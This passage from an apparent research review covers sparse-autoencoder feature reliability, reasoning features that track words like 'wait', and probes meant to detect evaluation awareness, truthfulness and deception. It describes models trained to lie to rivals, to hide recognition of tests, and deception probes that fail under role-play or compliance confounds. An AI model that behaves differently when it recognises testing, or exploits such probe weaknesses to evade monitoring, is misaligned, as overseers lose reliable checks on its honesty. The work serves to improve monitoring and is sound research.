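To check that the new passages were good enough, people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The test itself may still have caused some failures. Of eight features with high label scores and zero sensitivity, three may have failed because the new passages began with the relevant words, with no context before them.

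The 6% figure also leaves out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing on shortened versions of their own example passages. This removed 51% to 79% of features across the Gemma SAEs they tested, with larger SAEs losing more. The remaining features had an average sensitivity of 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with about a million. Absorption could explain part of this drop.

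#### Features near the cut-off

Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in SAEs that allow more active features. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse for less common features in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same features stayed active. For features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size made little difference.

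The cause seems to be the TopK cut-off, where a small change in wording can let one feature overtake another. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

The two studies may disagree because Tian and colleagues started mainly from each feature's strongest examples, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, however weak. Allowing more features to be active adds many weak activations, which would lower an average that includes them. Huang and colleagues also trained an SAE to keep features ranked above their closest competitors after paraphrasing. This raised the sensitivity of the less common features by 8.83 percentage points, with little loss in reconstruction.

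If a feature stops firing after a paraphrase, its label may be wrong even though the feature is working correctly. For example, a feature that responds to the word "lawyer" should stop firing when the text says "attorney" instead, so the label "legal professionals" would be too broad.

#### Changing a single word

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested much smaller changes. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features, but it never switched on or off the individual features that the researchers had selected in advance. For the switching-off test, the researchers chose the most active features on each text, so their staying on fits the finding that features well above the cut-off are stable.

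Changes designed to disrupt the SAE had a much larger effect. By searching for the most disruptive single-token change, the researchers could switch more than 60% of selected features on or off, and about 90% when they aimed only to switch them off. Probes trained on the model's own activations still identified the text's general subject, sentiment or harmfulness almost as often as before. The model therefore still represented the broad concept, even though the SAE's description of the text had changed.

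Some of the changes in features may have been correct, however, because the texts had only about 5 to 30 tokens, and replacing one token could change important details without affecting what the probes measured. The result matters most for monitoring, because a feature that works on ordinary text may fail when someone is trying to avoid it.

### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

If a better description would fit the feature, the fault is in the label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. One feature had a label about web development instructions but responded to the programming language Dart. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. New text written to fit the original labels didn't activate either feature. These examples were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's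 own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

Tian and colleagues also saw signs of this problem in early experiments, where adding an automated label to the example passages made the language model's new text less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general. Labels based on one dataset, or only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, can be wrong in the same way even if the feature is perfectly consistent. A better set of examples could fix these labels.

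A better label can't fix a feature that fires on some passages but not on equivalent ones, or a feature whose examples have nothing in common. Fixing these problems usually requires training the SAE differently.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for telling these cases apart. It shows an expert a feature's examples at several activation strengths, along with labels from three language models and three scores for each label. Three experts used it on 16,384 features from an SAE on Gemma-2-9B. Each expert judged 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

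| Diagnosis | Where the fault lies | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | no fault | 45–51% |
| The examples have no clear pattern | feature | 43–46% |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or word parts | label | 0.4–7% |
| The labels miss a pattern in topic or context | label | 1–4% |
| Two features divide a concept arbitrarily | feature | 0.1–0.3% |

All three experts concluded that most failures came from the features. But the shares are rough estimates, because the classifier produced most of them. On a reference set of 233 features, the experts' judgments had an average F1 score across categories of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. One of the researchers produced the reference set with help from a language model, so it isn't an independent standard. An expert who sees no pattern may also have overlooked one. One expert at first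 rejected the label "missing" for a feature, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted".

Automatic scores were still a poor substitute for looking at the examples. A method based only on scores accepted the labels of 58% of the features whose examples had no clear pattern. Its overall F1 score was 0.36, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's complete results and 0.62 for the three experts combined. The combined score is higher partly because at least one expert had judged every feature in the reference set by hand.

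One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels matched their features' examples, so looking at either set of examples alone would not have revealed that the first feature missed "state". Testing that feature on a list of words beginning with "sta", instead of only on words that already activated it, would have revealed the exception.

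## Reasoning features that respond to particular words

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer, with steps, checks and changes of plan. An SAE feature that fired whenever a model reasoned would help researchers tell real reasoning from text that only looks like it. Several groups have reported such features. They usually found them by comparing reasoning text with other text, but the two also differ in vocabulary.

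### Ranking features by contrast

Researchers call this comparison contrastive selection. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a typical version. They take 1,000 worked solutions and 1,000 passages of general text, record each feature's highest activation on each text, and rank the features by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

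Here $\bar{a}$ is the feature's average on each collection, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies within the collections. A value of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart.

A feature that detects a single word can rank very high. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on any text containing "wait" and 0 on all others, and "wait" appears in 60% of reasoning texts and 5% of other texts. The feature's $d$ is about 1.45. In the 14 main comparisons by Ma and colleagues, the average $d$ of the top 100 features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

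Words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are common in written-out reasoning because they mark a pause, an objection or the start of a step. This makes them confounds for the reasoning itself.

### What earlier studies claimed

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately used particular words to find reasoning features. They hypothesised that words expressing doubt, reflection or exploration mark the moments when a model is reasoning, and chose ten such words that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than the reference solutions to the same problems do. They then trained an SAE on a smaller model derived from R1 and scored each feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of those words, penalising features that responded to only a few of the ten. Of the 200 top-scoring features, they judged by hand that 46 fitted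 uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

The penalty discourages features that respond to one word, but not features that respond to hesitant wording in general. The hand check would miss these broader features too, because it used text from the same reasoning dataset, where they would look right every time.

Galichin and colleagues' comparison of models is better evidence. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then continued training it on reasoning text, on activations from the reasoning model, or on both. None of the 46 features had a match in the base model's SAE. Only 4% had a match after further training on reasoning text alone, compared with 51–60% after training on both. If the features detected only words, one might expect the base model's SAE to learn them from the words in the reasoning text. However, reasoning training could also have changed the direction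 the model uses for a word, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a feature whose direction has rotated.

They also steered the model by adding feature directions to its activations. The best feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. Another made the model's written reasoning up to 20.5% longer.

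In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made a similar claim without using an SAE. They used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which a reasoning model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled sentences and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting backtracking direction made models backtrack more on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

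If most backtracking sentences contain "wait", the backtracking direction will include whatever represents that word. Venhoff and colleagues avoided early layers where the directions closely resembled the tokens. This makes a direction that represents only the word less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from runs with written-out reasoning into runs without it, which raised the log-probability of the answer. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for behaviours such as backtracking in R1 itself. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steers base models with categories of reasoning found by an SAE. For one pair of models, 65–82% of the steered tokens fell under "problem restatement" and nearly all the rest under "metacognitive markers". Judging by these labels,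 much of the steering may have pushed the model towards a style of writing.

### Testing the features

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Specificity:** it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- **No spurious correlation:** it does not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
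- **Invariance:** it keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

Contrastive selection checks only the first. To check the others, they ran two experiments on 22 configurations, which varied the model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. They took the top 100 features in each configuration, except one in which only 78 qualified. The 14 main configurations cover two Gemma 3 models and the SAE from Galichin and colleagues.

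#### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. One method put three tokens at the front, while others scattered tokens through the passage, replaced existing words with them, or added short phrases. For each of eight methods, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, then classified the feature by the largest shift any method produced. The table gives the results for the main configurations.

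| Rise in activation (Cohen's $d$) | Classification | Share of all 1,400 candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 44% | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 12% | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 18% | 14–25% |
| below 0.2 | context-dependent | 26% | 10–55% |

Inserted words therefore raised the activity of between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the configuration. Keeping the best of eight methods does not inflate these figures much, because a shift of 0.2 between two sets of 500 passages would rarely occur by chance. But a shift of 0.2 is small and doesn't show that the words explain most of a feature's activity.

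The large effects are more convincing. In eight of the 14 configurations, the average rise from inserting words was larger than the average difference between real reasoning and ordinary text.

The effect was weaker in some other models. In two Gemma 2 models, inserted words raised the activation of 43–56% of the candidate features, but only 1–8% showed a large effect.

#### Searching for counterexamples

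A feature that ignores individual words could still respond to a sentence pattern. To look for such patterns, Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the strongest examples for up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. Gemini guessed what each feature was detecting and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is non-reasoning text that contains the suspected pattern. It counted if the feature fired more than half as strongly as on its strongest reasoning example.
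- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning example that avoids the pattern. It counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that strength.

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind. It then used all the evidence to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, and classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence.

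These examples come from one of the Gemma 3 configurations:

| What the feature seems to detect | Ordinary text that activated it | Reasoning that did not |
|---|---|---|
| the phrase "First, I need to" | wiping a table after dinner | adding two numbers of marbles, starting with "Start by noting" |
| words such as "separately" and "individually" | packing china | working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
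| words such as "categorize" and "thoroughly" | a description of a company safety manual | splitting a big software task "into smaller bits" |

The first feature fired about as strongly on text about household chores as on plans for solving a problem, as long as the text used the same opening phrase.

#### Steering with the top features

In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with its three highest-ranked features from one configuration.

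| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, but steering with two of the features clearly made the model worse. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Scores below that suggest steering disrupted the model's output in general.

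The results do not contradict the gains Galichin and colleagues found, because the models and features were different. A gain also would not show that a feature represents reasoning, since a feature that makes a model write "wait" more often could improve its answers by making it write more before answering.

### Why a sparse code might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might favour such words. Suppose that an activation vector from reasoning text has two parts:

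$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue such as "wait" and has the same strength $a$ in every reasoning text. The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning, which varies between texts. The theorem treats $g$ as random, spread evenly over $n$ other dimensions, with an average squared length of 1.

An ideal dictionary has one feature for each dimension, with all directions at right angles. With such a dictionary, the code that minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than $\lambda/2$.

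The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once, however large $n$ is. The rest of the reasoning has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{n}$ in each dimension, so more and more of it falls below the cut-off as $n$ grows. The theorem bounds how much of its energy (squared length) survives on average:

$$\frac{\text{energy kept}}{b^2} \le \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With a penalty ratio $\lambda/b$ of 0.2, the results are:

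| Dimensions ($n$) | $u$ | Most energy that can survive (bound) | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A formula in the proof gives the exact averages. If $a = b$, the cue keeps 81% of its energy in both cases. Similarly, the paper proves that for TopK with fixed $k$, the share of evenly spread variation that the code can keep shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

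The argument depends on the cue being the only thing the reasoning texts share. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, as strong as the cue, an L1 code would preserve it equally well by the same calculation. Reasoning might also consist of distinct operations, such as subtracting or checking a special case, each strong when it occurs and absent otherwise. An L1 code could preserve those too. The theorem therefore explains how an L1 code could preserve a cue rather than reasoning, but it is not evidence that reasoning in real models has the assumed form. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

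### How far the result reaches

The token injection results are good evidence that a feature can have a high contrastive ranking without being a reasoning feature. The finding that no feature passed is harder to interpret, because the definition is strict and the search allowed many chances to find a failure.

In the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, features failed to fire on an average of 6–15% of new passages written to resemble their examples. With 50 paraphrases, a search would probably find three failures even for a feature that failed at this rate. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give figures, 75% needed no more than two rounds, meaning that at least three out of at most ten paraphrases failed to activate the feature. A feature that misses one passage in ten would do this badly only about 7% of the time, so most of these features probably were sensitive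 to wording. The study lacks a useful control, which would be to run the same search on a feature with a well-tested label, such as the one for Arabic script.

The length of the texts may have affected which features ranked highest. Ma and colleagues cut each text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Long solutions often open by restating the problem and announcing a plan, while changes of plan come later. This could be why so many of the features respond to phrases like "First, I need to". For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were shared by the two reasoning datasets, which suggests that many of them track the style of one dataset.

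Some of Gemini's decisions about what counts as reasoning look doubtful. In one "non-reasoning" text, the narrator tries to figure out which button changes the hour on an alarm clock. One paraphrase that was supposed to preserve reasoning says only that surrounding information helps AI systems understand what users mean, which is a conclusion without steps. If the first text is practical reasoning and the second is not reasoning, the features responded correctly to both. People could check how common such cases are by rating the texts without seeing the activations.

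A word associated with reasoning may also help produce it. When a model writes "wait", the word becomes part of its input and may lead it to check its work. Galichin and colleagues report ablation experiments in which their ten words played a functional role in reasoning. A feature for "wait" could therefore affect how a model reaches its answer and still be a poor detector of reasoning, because it would also fire on a sign asking customers to wait. Inserting the word into a web page doesn't fully settle what the feature detects, because the feature may respond to the word itself, or the word may make the model treat the surrounding text as reasoning.

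Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They also chose their own candidates from the SAE trained by Galichin and colleagues, so they did not test the 46 hand-checked features as a set. Venhoff and colleagues' directions don't come from an SAE, so the result doesn't directly apply to those directions. Running the same kinds of counterexample on the 46 features and these directions would test the earlier claims more fairly.

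#### Features for longer stretches of text

SAEs trained on chunks of text depend less on individual words than SAEs trained on single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged activation vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. For each SAE, they selected one feature for backtracking and set its threshold so that it falsely flagged at most 5% of ordinary documents. They tested these features on 100 passages that a language model had rewritten to keep the backtracking but remove the usual words. The feature from one chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the passages, while features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

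The comparison put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewriting also removed words that had activated their features. But the 66% is still good evidence that the chunk-level feature doesn't need familiar words.

The improvement was smaller on a combined score for five kinds of reasoning. This score averages how often a feature fires on reasoning that lacks the usual words and how often it stays inactive when those words appear without reasoning, so a feature that never fired would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of another chunk-level design scored 59–64%.

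The test also used a base model that was only reading passages written by others, so it doesn't show whether the features detect when a model changes its own plan while solving a problem. To test that, researchers would need to run the chunk-level features on a reasoning model's own working, including solutions where it changes course without writing "wait" and others where it writes "wait" without changing course.

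## Probes for evaluation, truth and deception that respond to something else

Like the supposed reasoning features, a probe can respond to a confound if researchers train it on two sets of examples that differ in more than the intended property. This is especially likely for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, whether its answers are true, or whether it is deceiving someone, all of which matter for safety testing.

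A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still recognize the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. The newer model identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). A probe might detect recognition that the model doesn't put into words, or a lie that looks like an honest answer.

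The easiest ways to collect training data for such probes introduce confounds. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks and look like exam questions, while ordinary prompts come from chats. Lies usually come from models that researchers have told to lie, so the instruction to lie appears only in the dishonest examples.

### When two properties always occur together

A simplified example, not taken from these studies, shows why good results on such data don't settle what a probe detects. Let $c$ be a prompt's purpose (+1 for a test, −1 for an ordinary request) and $f$ its format (+1 for exam layout, −1 for free text). Suppose the probe's score is

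$$s = \alpha c + \beta f$$

and that a positive score means "test". If every test in the data has exam layout and every ordinary request is free text, then $c = f$ and $s = (\alpha+\beta)c$. Any probe with $\alpha+\beta > 0$ gets every example right, including new examples from the same sources. An ordinary request in exam layout has a score of $\beta-\alpha$, which is correct only if $\alpha > \beta$. The training data don't determine whether it is. Training tends to favour whichever property changes the activations more, because it can then separate the two classes with smaller weights.

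Most studies of these probes report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples in reverse.

Format alone is enough to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly in one widely used set of 400. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier using only word counts, with no access to a language model's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choice" with tests and words such as "write" and "message" with ordinary use.

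### Crossing format with purpose

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated whether a prompt is a test from whether it is written as an exam question by building all four combinations. The tests were exam questions from standard benchmarks and free-text opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The ordinary requests came from shared ChatGPT conversations, and a language model rewrote some of them as exam questions.

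Devbunova then trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one on the usual two kinds of prompt and one on all four. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request, free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request, exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

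In the terms of the example above, $\beta$ was larger than $\alpha$ in the first probe. Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the prompts in the usual training set. A formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the first probe classified almost none of the ordinary requests as tests when the language model rewrote them in academic prose without the exam layout.

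Some rewritten questions accidentally included an answer. Removing these answers raised the share of prompts classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers were not what made the prompts look like benchmark items.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. The ordinary requests in both formats all came from the same source, and none of the tests did, so the probe could have learned to recognise material from that source without learning anything about purpose. The free-text tests are also doubtful examples, since the opening line of a dialogue doesn't obviously belong to a test. Neither probe classified any prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. Those prompts are harmful requests with few signs of a test, so the model may not recognise them as tests either, but the result doesn't support the idea that the second probe learned a general concept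 of evaluation.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models themselves classify the same four kinds of prompt. The best of 32 model configurations reached an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts because it relied on the format.

#### SAE features for tests

Nayan and colleagues also looked for SAE features that distinguish tests from ordinary use in Gemma 3 1B, a small model. Most of those with the largest differences seemed to track formatting. Average activations for two of them show why crossing the properties helps:

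| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, exam format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Test, free text | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary request, exam format | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary request, free text | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary request, formal free text | 46.6 | 1.1 |

Feature 547 had the largest excess on tests, averaging 23.1 against 15.9 on ordinary requests. But nearly all of its activity on tests came from the dialogue lines, and it fired just as strongly on ordinary requests in formal prose. On average it hardly fired on anything in exam format, which doesn't fit the paper's description of it as responding to the layout of structured questions.

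Feature 15800 fired on exam questions but not on ordinary requests in the same format. Its direction promotes words for "statement" in several languages, so it may respond to a common type of exam question. It did not fire on the free-text tests. The researchers call their analysis, which covers one small model, exploratory.

They also report evidence that a signal survives changes in wording. A probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. However, these prompts came from the set on which Noël's word counts scored 0.993, and the most damaging rewrite only added a passage to the start of each prompt, leaving the original wording for the probe to use. On the four-way data, probes on ten Gemma models scored above chance, between 0.63 and 0.75 at their best layers, but choosing the best layer from dozens after seeing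 the results inflates these figures.

### What the model itself recognises

A model may also use exam format to recognise a test. If it does, a probe that responds to format would mislabel an exam-style prompt that isn't a test, but would correctly detect that the model had classified the prompt as one.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. The share was about 60% near 12 billion parameters, and larger models more often recognised a known benchmark or inferred the purpose of the question. The models' stated reasons may differ from how they reached their answers.

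To get a label for recognition itself, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. They checked whether ten probes built on the original model could predict the symbol, scoring each dataset separately so that a probe could not succeed just by telling datasets apart.

Four of the probes came from contrasting statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Their median AUROCs over four datasets were 0.45–0.56 just before the model began reasoning. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests. Its median was 0.661, but it was close to chance on two of the datasets.

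One of the contrast-based probes scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but the first word of each BBH prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol on its own with an AUROC of 0.973. The same probe scored 0.44–0.49 on the other three datasets.

The symbol is an imperfect label. The trained model added it to 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU but to only 5% of HarmBench prompts, so the symbol largely follows exam-like cues. When the system prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested, which suggests that the symbol also depends on what the model has been told.

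#### The wording of matched prompts

Contrasting prompts can contain the same task and differ only in whether they announce a test. This removes confounds in the task, but the wording of the announcement can still be a confound. Noël paired each of six descriptions of a test with each of six descriptions of ordinary use, using the same tasks throughout, which gave 36 directions per model. Directions from different wordings had a cosine similarity of about 0.37, compared with 0.9995 when only the tasks changed.

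The choice of wording also changed a conclusion about model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, three directions that differed only in the wording used to describe ordinary use gave correlations with size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but in two other model families the correlation could also be positive or negative depending on the wording. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether these scores rise or fall with size, and Noël obtained a range that includes both results by changing the wording.

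Carefully matched training pairs don't remove confounds from the test set. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 matched pairs and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. But they tested it on real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark, which differ in much more than purpose. The probe's scores also had a correlation below 0.19 with how clearly each model's output showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of the outputs showed no such awareness, so there was little variation for any probe to predict.

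### Truth and the expected answer

Truth probes have a similar problem if researchers train them only on cases where the model is supposed to be honest. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

| Who is asking | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
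| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical for an ally, so a probe trained on those cases gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to detect the truth or the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. For a rival, the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two properties must add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it gave false answers to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer on rival cases and 0.006 for the truth. The truth could still be read from the activations, because a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for it. The second probe can't get this result by adding up information about the expected answer and the person asking, because the truth matches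 the expected answer for an ally and is its opposite for a rival. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of including both cases. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so the probes couldn't rely on a fixed answer symbol.

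Ally-only training does not always produce a below-chance score. The scores were 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The labels are ambiguous, and the model's activations determine which property the probe follows.

The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe might have been detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both cases was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain as copying. But the models lied less reliably in this version, so it doesn't fully reproduce the main result.

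#### Retraining the probe for each condition

Differences between conditions can also come from retraining the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each, using only ally cases. On rival cases, these probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same cases. It scored 0.986 for the instruction whose own probe scored 0.080. Both probes had been perfect on new ally cases, so the usual check on such cases would not have revealed a problem with either.

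A frozen probe can miss information that has moved to a different direction. Jayabahu trained a probe on stated bits, and its score fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while a retrained probe scored 1.000. Reporting both scores helps show whether the information has disappeared or only the old probe has stopped working.

### Lies, role-play and obedience

Researchers often label lies by the instruction they gave. Jayabahu points out that this label can differ from whether the model lied. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, the two agree at a rate of

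$$\frac{(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}}{2}$$

where $d$ is how often the model lies under each instruction. As an invented example, a model that lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to lie gives an agreement of 89%. The label still matches the instruction perfectly, so training would favour a probe that detects the instruction. If the model always obeys, agreement is 100% and the labels can't distinguish lying from being told to lie.

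Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with spontaneous lies, which it told because the situation gave it an incentive. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, while the best probe trained on instructed lies had 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Probes trained on instructed lies therefore detected more than the instruction to lie, but spontaneous lies seem to be better training data, at least in this model. However, a probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

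von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at role-play. They had three models answer factual questions normally and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. That definition is debatable for a character who is meant to be wrong, but a user would receive the same false information either way.

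Most of the earlier probes they tested separated true from false answers well at first. However, the system prompt gave the answer away, since only the false answers came with an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which a possible confound pointed away from the truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give another one.
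- **Character's belief:** the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say it.
- **Compliance:** the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier approaches and for the researchers' redesigned probe.

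| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
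| Redesigned data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception ranked truth in reverse on the test of a character's belief. Compliance can't fully explain the role-play failures, though, because the probe with the worst compliance score, 0.032, still scored 0.901 when the true answer went against the character prompt. Obeying a formatting rule and staying in character may affect activations differently.

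The redesigned probe uses simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. In two-thirds of its training examples, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also follows the instruction. In the other third, the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, but the researchers still label both answers by whether they are true. A probe that detected whether an answer follows the instruction would misclassify these examples.

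Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounds, as they acknowledge. The role-play results are better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters. In each role-play condition, the redesigned probe was the only one to score at least 0.900 on all three models.

### Building better training and test data

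These studies all vary the concept and the suspected confound independently, then test the probe on examples where the two disagree. Matched pairs help because whatever the two examples share can't explain a difference in the probe's output. Researchers should then keep the probe fixed while they change the dataset, the wording or the source of the lies. Inserting words into ordinary text tested the reasoning features in a similar way.

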